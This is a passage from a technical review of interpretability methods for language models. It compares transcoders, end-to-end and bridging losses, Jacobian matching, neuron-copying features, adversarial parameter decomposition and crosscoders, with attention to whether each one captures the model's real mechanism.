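They infer that some of what transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because their linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence and the published transcoders weren't. Some of the advantage could come from the training target and not from the neurons. Either way, the result shows that a surrogate with lower squared error can make the whole network run worse than one with higher error.

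End-to-end training targets the final prediction directly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an early form that Braun and colleagues introduced for SAEs in 2024. The SAE replaces the state at one layer, the rest of the network runs on the result, and training minimises

$$D_{KL}\left(\hat{p} \,\|\, p\right),$$

where $p$ is the original network's prediction and $\hat{p}$ is the prediction with the SAE in place. The SAE can then ignore any part of the state that doesn't affect the next token.

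The drawback is that many different intermediate states can lead to the same prediction. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) gives this as the reason that training on KL divergence alone worsens the reconstruction of the layer itself. Surrogates at every layer allow even more such states, because one surrogate can cancel another's error. Together they can produce the right prediction even if none of them describes its own layer correctly.

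Bushnaq and colleagues also found a sign of this freedom when they trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights. For each feature in one run, they found the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarities. The average was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained layerwise and 0.44 for those trained end-to-end. This suggests that matching each MLP's output narrows down the possible features much more than matching the final prediction does. But Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter, because a network may have many equally good decompositions, and a method could also find the same wrong features every time.

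The high score may also not hold for larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined a transcoder with about 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a close match in a second run for fewer than a third of the features. Their criterion was stricter, though, because both the encoder and decoder vectors had to match.

A compromise is to train layerwise first and then briefly on both targets. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* does this for SAEs, with the loss

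$$\left\lVert x - \hat{x} \right\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{KL} .$$

It resets $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms are equally large. The SAEs gained slightly more from this short phase than from full end-to-end training, without much harm to the reconstruction. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning transcoders on KL divergence can also improve the network's performance with them in place. The protocol experiment used KL divergence alone, so it is unclear whether adding the squared error would have prevented the overfitting.

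### The bridging loss

A network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixtures of original and replaced layers, or about 268 million for 28 layers. Surrogates that describe their own layers correctly should work in all of these mixtures, but end-to-end training with every layer replaced tests only one. To cover more of them, Hu and colleagues use a bridging loss, which starts a run in one version of the network, original or replaced, and finishes it in the other.

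Let $h_\ell$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ be the states after layer $\ell$ in the original and the replacement model, and let $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat{M}_{>\ell}$ be the remaining layers of each. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{KL}\left(p \,\|\, M_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\right) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{KL}\left(p \,\|\, \hat{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\right).$$

The first sum is small if the original's later layers can use the states that the surrogates produce. This makes it harder for an early surrogate to leave a mistake for a later one to fix. The second sum is small if the later surrogates work on the original's states, so they can't rely on a particular pattern of earlier errors. To save compute, Hu and colleagues pick one random layer at each training step and switch only there. They also add the ordinary KL divergence and the squared error of the states to the loss. The full method takes about three times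 as much compute as training on the squared error alone.

The bridging loss has been used for transcoder adapters, which are easier to train than full surrogates. Each adapter runs alongside an MLP from the model before reasoning training and has to supply only what that training changed in the MLP. The old MLPs still compute most of the output, so the results show what the bridging loss can do but not how well a complete replacement would perform.

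Without adapters, the reasoning model with its old MLPs predicted a different top token from the true reasoning model 28.5% of the time. Adapters reduced this to 13.6% at an L0 of 0.1 and 9.2% at an L0 of 10. Fine-tuning all the MLPs directly on the same kind of data gave 8.5%, so the denser adapters came close to the best result the data allowed.

Hu and colleagues also put adapters into only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with adapters in every layer, and it fell steadily as they used fewer. This suggests that the adapters did not depend on later ones to correct their errors, since some partial replacements should then have done worse than the full one. When they trained adapters without the bridging loss, the squared error of the states remained very low, but the KL divergence of the partial replacements rose, especially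 when the adapters replaced the final layers. A small squared error therefore did not guarantee that the adapters would work with the remaining original layers.

The adapted models could also generate thousands of tokens of reasoning. This tests error accumulation much more severely than predicting one token at a time, because each generated token becomes part of the later input. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks nearly matched the original's. With the 7-billion-parameter model, some responses degenerated into repetition, and most of these failures would not show up in an average over single tokens. The repetition occurred in 3.3% of responses at an L0 of about 10 and in 12% at an L0 of 0.1, compared with 0.2% for the original.

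## Does a surrogate that matches a layer's outputs work as the layer does?

A surrogate that matches a layer's outputs doesn't necessarily work as the layer does. Training compares a transcoder's outputs with the MLP's on a sample of text, so a wrong method that gives the right outputs on that sample scores as well as the right one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call output matching a behavioural criterion, which can separate two mechanisms only if they behave differently in the tests. In the *Sparse Transformer* testbed, for instance, the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output almost perfectly with vectors that were quite far from the true ones.

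Šekrst and Geld prefer to check an explanation by intervening on the original model. In their main example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an attribution graph showed a "Texas" feature active before the answer "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and added one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the intervention would probably have failed. But the check still depends partly on the transcoder, which supplied the feature that the researchers changed, and it takes a lot of work for each prompt.

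### How a surrogate memorises a common input

Olah's 2025 note shows in a toy case how a surrogate of a single layer can get the mechanism wrong. The layer takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most entries of a typical input are zero, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a feature of the form

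$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which Olah calls a datapoint feature. It detects $p$ and outputs $p$. Nothing in the layer corresponds to it, since the layer treats $p$ like any other input.

The datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty. Three of the correct features are active on $p$, one for each nonzero entry. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature has an activation of $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and gives the right output by itself. The three ordinary features shift during training so that they are inactive on $p$. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often $p$ appeared multiplied by how strongly the loss penalised activity.

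Both conditions probably hold for transcoders of language models, because ordinary text is full of repeated phrases. But language models also memorise some phrases, and a transcoder should have features for those. A feature that responds only to a stock phrase could therefore be correct or an artefact, and its activations alone aren't enough to tell which.

In the toy case, a small change to the input shows that the transcoder works differently from the layer. If the first entry of $p$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first three outputs become $(1.1, 1, 1)$. The datapoint feature's activation also rises to 1.1, but this activation scales the feature's whole output vector, so the transcoder returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$.

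### Matching the slopes

The Jacobian collects all such responses in a matrix, with one entry for how much each output changes per small change in each input. For the first three entries at $p$, the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

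Olah's remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 here. For a real MLP the full matrices would be far too expensive to compute at every training step. Multiplying both by a random vector $v$ and comparing the results is much cheaper, and the average of

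$$\left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \right\rVert^2$$

over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty. In the example, there are eight vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. Two of them give 12 and six give 4, for an average of 6.

Adding this penalty removed the datapoint feature from the toy transcoder, although the ordinary features for the three entries remained slightly off. Training can also lower the penalty without correcting the mechanism, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty. Replacing the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active features makes this workaround harder.

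Matching a layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Suppose a network stores one feature across ten neurons that also help store other features. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons represent. The weak directions are side effects of superposition, so a surrogate that reproduced them would be harder to read and no more accurate about what matters. The note is informal, and Olah tested the remedy only on the toy problem.

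In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used Jacobians to test transcoders of an 18-layer language model. They treated the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's Jacobian as two long vectors and averaged the cosine similarity between them over many inputs. This Jacobian alignment would be 0.58 for the matrices above, even though the layer and the transcoder give identical outputs at $p$. In the language model, larger transcoders seemed to have worse alignment.

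Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break computations into pieces that are too small. For addition, they had found transcoder features that form a lookup table of single facts, such as that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Other work suggests that models represent numbers geometrically, so one simple transformation could cover many such facts. The lookup table gives the right sums but misses this structure.

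Their alternative replaces each feature's fixed output vector with a matrix:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi\left(e_t \cdot x - b_t\right) U_t V_t\, x .$$

When unit $t$ is active, it applies the linear map $U_t V_t$ to the input, so a single unit can respond to many directions. At the same L0, these surrogates had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders, and their alignment was more stable as they got larger. However, the units are harder to interpret because what each one adds to the output depends on the input. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary.

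### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their most active features were close copies of single MLP neurons.

To compare a feature with a gated neuron, they needed a single input direction for the neuron, which multiplies two readings of its input. When the gate reading is large, the function $g$ barely changes it, so the activation is roughly $(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w^{\text{up}} \cdot x)$. The slope of this product is

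$$\left(w^{\text{up}} \cdot x\right) w^{\text{gate}} + \left(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x\right) w^{\text{up}} .$$

The slope points along $w^{\text{up}} + w^{\text{gate}}$ if the up and gate readings are both positive and about equally large, and along $w^{\text{up}} - w^{\text{gate}}$ if the up reading is negative instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat every neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations.

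A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector closely matches one of these directions and whose decoder vector closely matches the same neuron's output vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, the features that pass this threshold form a visibly separate cluster.

| Transcoder | Share of features, two thirds of the way through (threshold 0.6) | Share of activations, same layer (threshold 0.6) | Share of activations, second half of the layers (threshold 0.7) |
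|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, "small" L0 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, "small" L0 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B, "small" L0 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B, "small" L0 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most transcoders, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. Their share is higher in larger Gemma models because those models have more neurons to copy, while the transcoders stay the same width.

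The claim that neuron features account for over half of late-layer activations depends on the threshold and the layers. Under the stricter threshold, neuron features' average share over the second half of the layers ranges from 14% to 59%, and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. They are less common in early layers. In the "small" Gemma 3 4B transcoders, their share rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half from the middle of the network onwards.

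A feature whose weights match a neuron's usually activates with it. For the pairs with the closest encoder match, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly which tokens the feature was active on. The prediction was poor for pairs with an encoder similarity below 0.5, even though their decoder vectors matched well. Features that match neurons are also more selective than the neurons themselves. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

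Neuron features are important in attribution graphs. They made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, and pruning hardly changed that share. Other researchers had already traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a case study, removing the contributions of the transcoder features that matched those neurons cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

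### What the other features contribute

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

$$J_{\text{transcoder}}(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active}} d_i\, e_i^\top ,$$

so Shabalin and Piotrowski could measure how well different groups of features matched the MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were as follows:

| Features included | Jacobian alignment with the MLP |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
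| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

Leaving out every feature that wasn't a copy of a neuron made almost no difference. The pattern was similar in the late layers of the 4, 12 and 27 billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, except in the last few layers. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

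An alignment of 0.3 is weaker evidence against a surrogate than it looks. A few dozen active features can't reproduce a Jacobian with thousands of dimensions, so the highest possible score is below 1, and Olah's argument suggests that part of the Jacobian isn't worth matching. But neither point fully explains the 0.05, because a feature that the network really spreads over ten neurons should still match the one strong direction those neurons produce together.

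However, the Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes. Take again a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.4. Its slope is zero, so a surrogate that leaves the neuron out matches the slope exactly. But raising $a$ to 0.9 gives the neuron an activation of 0.3, which the surrogate misses. Researchers often test attribution graphs by turning features off or scaling them to several times their original value, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test changes of that size. The other features could be better or worse at predicting such effects than you would expect from the 0.05.

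### Which features return in a second run

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a feature stable if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. All the transcoders were for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Stable features that copy a neuron | Share of activations from stable features |
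|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoders about thirty times wider only roughly doubled the number of stable features. With a million features, about 22,000 were stable, which is close to twice the layer's 10,240 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that greater width alone is unlikely to uncover many more stable features.

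Part of the instability may come from the training procedure. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of neuron features had moved almost completely away from their random starting directions, while those of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. Vectors that keep much of their starting direction will differ between runs that start from different random directions.

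JumpReLU also gave very different results. At a width of 262,000, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four in five of its stable features weren't copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these other features are. Their existence seriously weakens the broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, especially since the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 transcoders in the study use JumpReLU.

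A feature can be stable across runs and still be wrong. A datapoint feature like Olah's would probably appear in every run, because the data always includes the repeated input.

### Neurons as a baseline

If transcoders owe so much of their accuracy to copied neurons, researchers could perhaps use the neurons themselves. In Gemma 3 4B, a baseline made of the most active neurons and a trained linear correction had a lower KL divergence from the original network than transcoders did, but a higher squared error. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in the other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Without the correction, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B did worse than transcoders on both measures, so the baseline's advantage in KL divergence depends on the correction as well as the neurons.

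Neurons also did well in a test of how much a single unit reveals about a text, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and programming code. For each task, the researchers picked one neuron or one transcoder feature and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons had a higher average AUC than transcoder features on all eight models. The gap was small for Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 to 0.845) and largest for Gemma 2 2B (0.851 to 0.780).

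Results for attribution graphs were more mixed. The researchers measured how much of each graph's influence on the output passed through features rather than error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### Word pairs and the colour red

Transcoders did better than neurons in the test of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma 3 4B transcoders and in none for the neurons.

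The neurons still averaged an AUC of 0.988 on the pairs. A neuron that responds to many things can separate "social security" from near misses without representing the phrase. The same could be true of the 113 classification tasks, so the neurons' higher scores there are weak evidence that they represent the concepts better.

The transcoders' advantage depends a lot on how they are trained. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with Matryoshka training found the right pair in 21.7% of cases, an ordinary TopK transcoder in 2.6%, and neurons in 0.6%. Having many more neurons also seems to help. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the experts' neurons found the right pair in 20.1% of cases.

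The word-pair test covers only the first six layers, where neuron features are relatively rare. Transcoders may therefore reveal the most beyond individual neurons in early layers and mainly copy neurons in later ones. But the test doesn't show that the MLP treats each pair as a unit. Frequent word pairs are also the kind of repeated input that could produce a datapoint feature, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents these features.

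In one late-layer example, a transcoder seems to clarify what neurons do. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder's features combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. This is what transcoders are supposed to do, but one prompt doesn't show how often they succeed.

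### Splitting the network's own weights

Another way to avoid a surrogate with the wrong mechanism is to build the explanation from the network's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, do this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta .$$

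Each part takes the dot product of its input with the vector $V_c$ and outputs a multiple of $U_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. Unlike transcoder features, the parts have no activation function of their own, and the network keeps its original nonlinearities.

The network doesn't need every part on every input. If an input is perpendicular to $V_c$, for example, part $c$ has no effect on it. A second network learns to estimate the causal importance $g_c$ of each part for each token, from 0 for a part that can be removed to 1 for a part that must stay. To test these estimates, VPD replaces the weight matrix with

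$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1 .$$

An important part stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from zero to full. The network's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to make the predictions as bad as possible. Other penalties keep the importance estimates low and discourage parts from being important on many tokens.

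Removing all the unimportant parts together would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one part adds a vector to the output and another subtracts the same vector, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant even though removing either one alone would change the output.

A decomposition could even pass the weak test by memorising the data. It could contain a separate part for each training text that produces the right output on its own and is marked as important only for that text. The predictions would be perfect with all the other parts removed, but the parts would not help explain how the network works. VPD's test would also switch on some of the parts for other texts, which would make the output wrong. It therefore discourages the kind of memorisation in Olah's toy case.

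Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the same 67-million-parameter model that they used to compare the three test protocols. They split its 24 weight matrices, including those in the attention layers, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 across the whole network were important at each token position. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant parts were given random strengths, and to 2.94 when only the important parts were left.

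Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using one part that was involved in predicting text emoticons. Changing the part's output made the model more likely to complete emoticons with an "o", which suggests that its label is accurate. However, they chose an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning performed better.

### Does VPD do better than transcoders?

In the main comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs and measured how much the loss rose. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per MLP or the total number of active parameters. They used three measures because a rank-one part isn't directly comparable to a transcoder feature.

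Much of this lead seems to come from the training target. VPD is trained on the network's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 under their own training protocol, versus about 0.42 for VPD. But VPD's results barely changed between the three test protocols, whereas the transcoders failed when the protocol changed.

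VPD also seems less prone to feature splitting, in which a larger surrogate replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features at both widths tested. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between its smallest and largest versions. However, VPD's parts match poorly between runs in general, which also reduces the chance of finding more than one match, so this second comparison is less convincing.

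Two VPD runs with different random starting weights had an average best-match similarity of 0.48 for the output vectors and 0.52 for the input vectors. Both are slightly above the 0.44 for per-layer transcoders trained on the final predictions, but well below the 0.81 for those trained on each MLP's output. VPD therefore doesn't resolve the instability across seeds.

The adversarial test is central to VPD's claim to faithfulness, but its results depend heavily on how long the optimiser searches for a harmful combination:

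| Optimisation steps in the attack | KL divergence from the original network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With 20 attack steps, the network still generates text that isn't complete nonsense. With 160 or more, its predictions are almost unrelated to the original's, even though the attack changes only the remainder and parts that VPD rated as less than fully important. So the importance estimates are fairly reliable for random removals but not for the most damaging ones.

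Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Because of superposition, even unused parts produce a little interference, and a strong enough attack can combine enough of it to change the output. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, which would make a decomposition's faithfulness depend on its intended use.

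## Which computations spread over several layers do per-layer surrogates miss?

Surrogates can be accurate at every layer and still describe a network badly if the network spreads its work over several layers. This can happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse. A feature can persist in the residual stream after one layer writes it, so that later layers can read it. Several layers can each add part of a feature. Or layers can carry out successive steps, with one transforming what an earlier layer produced.

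Persistence is mainly a problem for SAEs, which also have to describe what earlier layers left in the stream. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which features A and B are in the stream at five consecutive layers. The MLPs at the third and fourth layers combine them into a feature C, which is still there at the fifth. SAEs at these layers need five copies each of A and B and three of C, or 13 features for three concepts. Per-layer transcoders describe only what each MLP adds, so they need just two features at these layers, both for C.

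Per-layer transcoders also suit computations that happen in successive steps. In the Dallas example, the steps to "Texas" and "Austin" can each have their own feature, with an edge connecting the two features.

Features that several layers build together are harder for per-layer surrogates to capture. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that two neighbouring MLPs are almost parallel branches, because both read from the residual stream and add to it. The only difference is that the later MLP can also read what the earlier one wrote. A network with more layers than a computation has steps may well split one step between several MLPs, which is called cross-layer superposition.

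### AND gates that belong to no single layer

A toy network receives many on-off inputs, few of them on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues published a way to do this with shared neurons, and Shi and colleagues describe it. Each ReLU neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. The AND of a pair is the average activation of all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. Other inputs can activate some of these neurons, but rarely most of them.

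We can now spread the neurons at random over four MLPs. Each MLP reads the inputs from one part of the residual stream and writes its results to another, so no MLP reads what another has written. The network still computes the same function, but no layer contains the gates.

Suppose the subsets of 12 neurons contain both $a$ and $b$, with 2, 5, 1 and 4 of these neurons in the four layers. Three of the 12 subsets also contain $c$, two of them in layer 1 and one in layer 2. The stream then holds these values for "$a$ and $b$":

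| After layer | $a$ and $b$ are on | $a$ and $c$ are on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

After layer 4, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in both cases. After layer 1, the value is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. An SAE trained after layer 1 can still find the inputs, but the results are only partly computed at that point. A transcoder for layer 1 could reproduce the MLP perfectly by copying its neurons, but the transcoder's features would then represent random subsets of the inputs, and none would represent "$a$ and $b$".

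The construction shows that such a network is possible, but it is not evidence that real networks work this way. Its accuracy guarantee requires a number of neurons that grows with the eighth power of $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion. Shi and colleagues also found no published limit on how many features a network can distribute over several layers.

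Some evidence suggests that training produces similar arrangements in small networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network with 25 neurons in each of two MLPs to compute functions of 100 inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that this network uses neurons from both layers to compute individual functions. Both papers split the network's weights into parts, as VPD later did, and look for parts that span the layers. The second paper's method also worked on a network with 51 neurons in three MLPs and 102 inputs, whereas the first paper's method struggled with more than two layers.

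These networks may only seem to compute more functions than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a later study of the one-layer version, in which the apparent advantage came from how the fixed random embedding mixes the inputs and disappeared without that mixing. The versions with more layers perform the same task, so they support the claim that training can spread a function over layers more strongly than the claim that this spreading lets a network compute more functions.

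### What partial contributions cost

Suppose three MLPs each write a vector of length 1 in the same direction, making one feature of length 3. Per-layer transcoders need three active features to represent it, one in each layer, while a dictionary shared by all three layers needs one. If a network built 100 of a token's features this way, an attribution graph based on per-layer transcoders would have 300 nodes for them instead of 100.

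The transcoders might also omit the feature. Omitting a vector of length 1 adds 1 to a layer's squared error, assuming the vector is perpendicular to the other errors. If the penalty for each active feature is 2, every transcoder lowers its loss by omitting its part. The feature then disappears from all three surrogates, although it is in the stream with length 3. A shared feature would remove a total error of 3 for the same penalty of 2, so training would keep it. An ordinary transcoder would also keep the feature if one MLP wrote all of it, because omitting it would add 9 to the error. So per-layer surrogates are most likely to miss features built from small contributions by many layers.

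### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and compared two attribution graphs. The graph built with per-layer transcoders had a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. In the graph built with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. The average path from the input to the output had 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

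Ameisen and colleagues attribute the long path to amplification, in which similar features activate each other in sequence. They warn that such chains can break. If one transcoder lacks its Copenhagen feature, that layer's contribution ends up in an unexplained error node. If each of the seven features had an independent 90% chance of being in its dictionary, the chance of having all seven would be only 48%.

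How much a missing feature matters depends on which earlier features the later ones read from. The residual stream keeps every earlier contribution, so a later Copenhagen feature might read directly from the first one. If the fifth feature received equal input from the four before it and one of those was missing, an error node would supply a quarter of its input, and a researcher could still trace the rest. But if each feature read mainly from the one just before it, the trace would end at the missing feature.

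*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a rough measure of how accurately links between neighbouring layers describe a model's computation. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each layer of three image models and linked the features layer by layer into circuits. When they set a circuit's features at one layer to their median values, its later features weakened by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The links therefore reflect real effects, but nearly half of the later activation remained, probably because some of the information took routes outside the circuit.

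### What crosscoders find in common between layers

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to find features that layers share. It reads and writes several layers at once. If $a^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} .$$

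Each feature has a single activation for the whole network but a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\ell}$ for each layer. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert d_i^{\ell} \right\rVert .$$

A feature with decoder vectors of length 1 at three layers has the same penalty as three separate SAE features with decoder vectors of length 1, so the loss is comparable with the total loss of a set of SAEs.

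In one experiment, a crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 per-layer SAEs with the same total number of features, so the layers must have a lot in common. However, a crosscoder feature takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE features, one per layer. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

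Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it, but many still had sizeable decoder vectors at most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues consider this consistent with cross-layer superposition, but they note that a feature could look the same if one layer produced it and the next amplified it. They say only studying the circuit could distinguish the two explanations.

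The features' directions also changed considerably from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong. In another experiment, a crosscoder read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructed both that state and the MLP's output. Many features appeared in both, but often in quite different directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the benefit of crosscoders as letting features "jump" over layers that leave them unchanged. Many of the shared features don't seem to fit that description, because the MLPs apparently output them in new directions.

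Decoder vectors can also give a misleading picture of which layers a feature depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. They set the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time to zero and measured $S_i^{\ell}$, the average relative change in feature $i$'s activation. Their measure of how widely a feature depends on the layers is

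$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}} ,$$

which is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. The average was about 2. The same ratio for the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. That may be too harsh, because if a feature persists through all eight layers, a crosscoder can read it from any one of them and reconstruct it in the rest. A low score shows that the crosscoder could detect the feature without the other layers, but the feature may still be present in them.

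To fix the problem, they made the features build their weights from a shared set of patterns across layers and hid random layers from the encoder during training. The average score roughly doubled, but only with both changes. The increase follows partly from the method, because hiding layers forces the encoder to read several. A language model also classified many more features as representing a meaning instead of a surface pattern such as digits. In Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319 of 16,384 features. But on six text classification tasks, the version that never hid layers did better on all four models. Greater dependence on several layers therefore doesn't explain the improvement in classification over standard crosscoders.

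### One dictionary for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states from every layer, treating each layer's state as a separate example. Each of its features has one fixed direction and a separate activation at each layer, unlike a crosscoder feature. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

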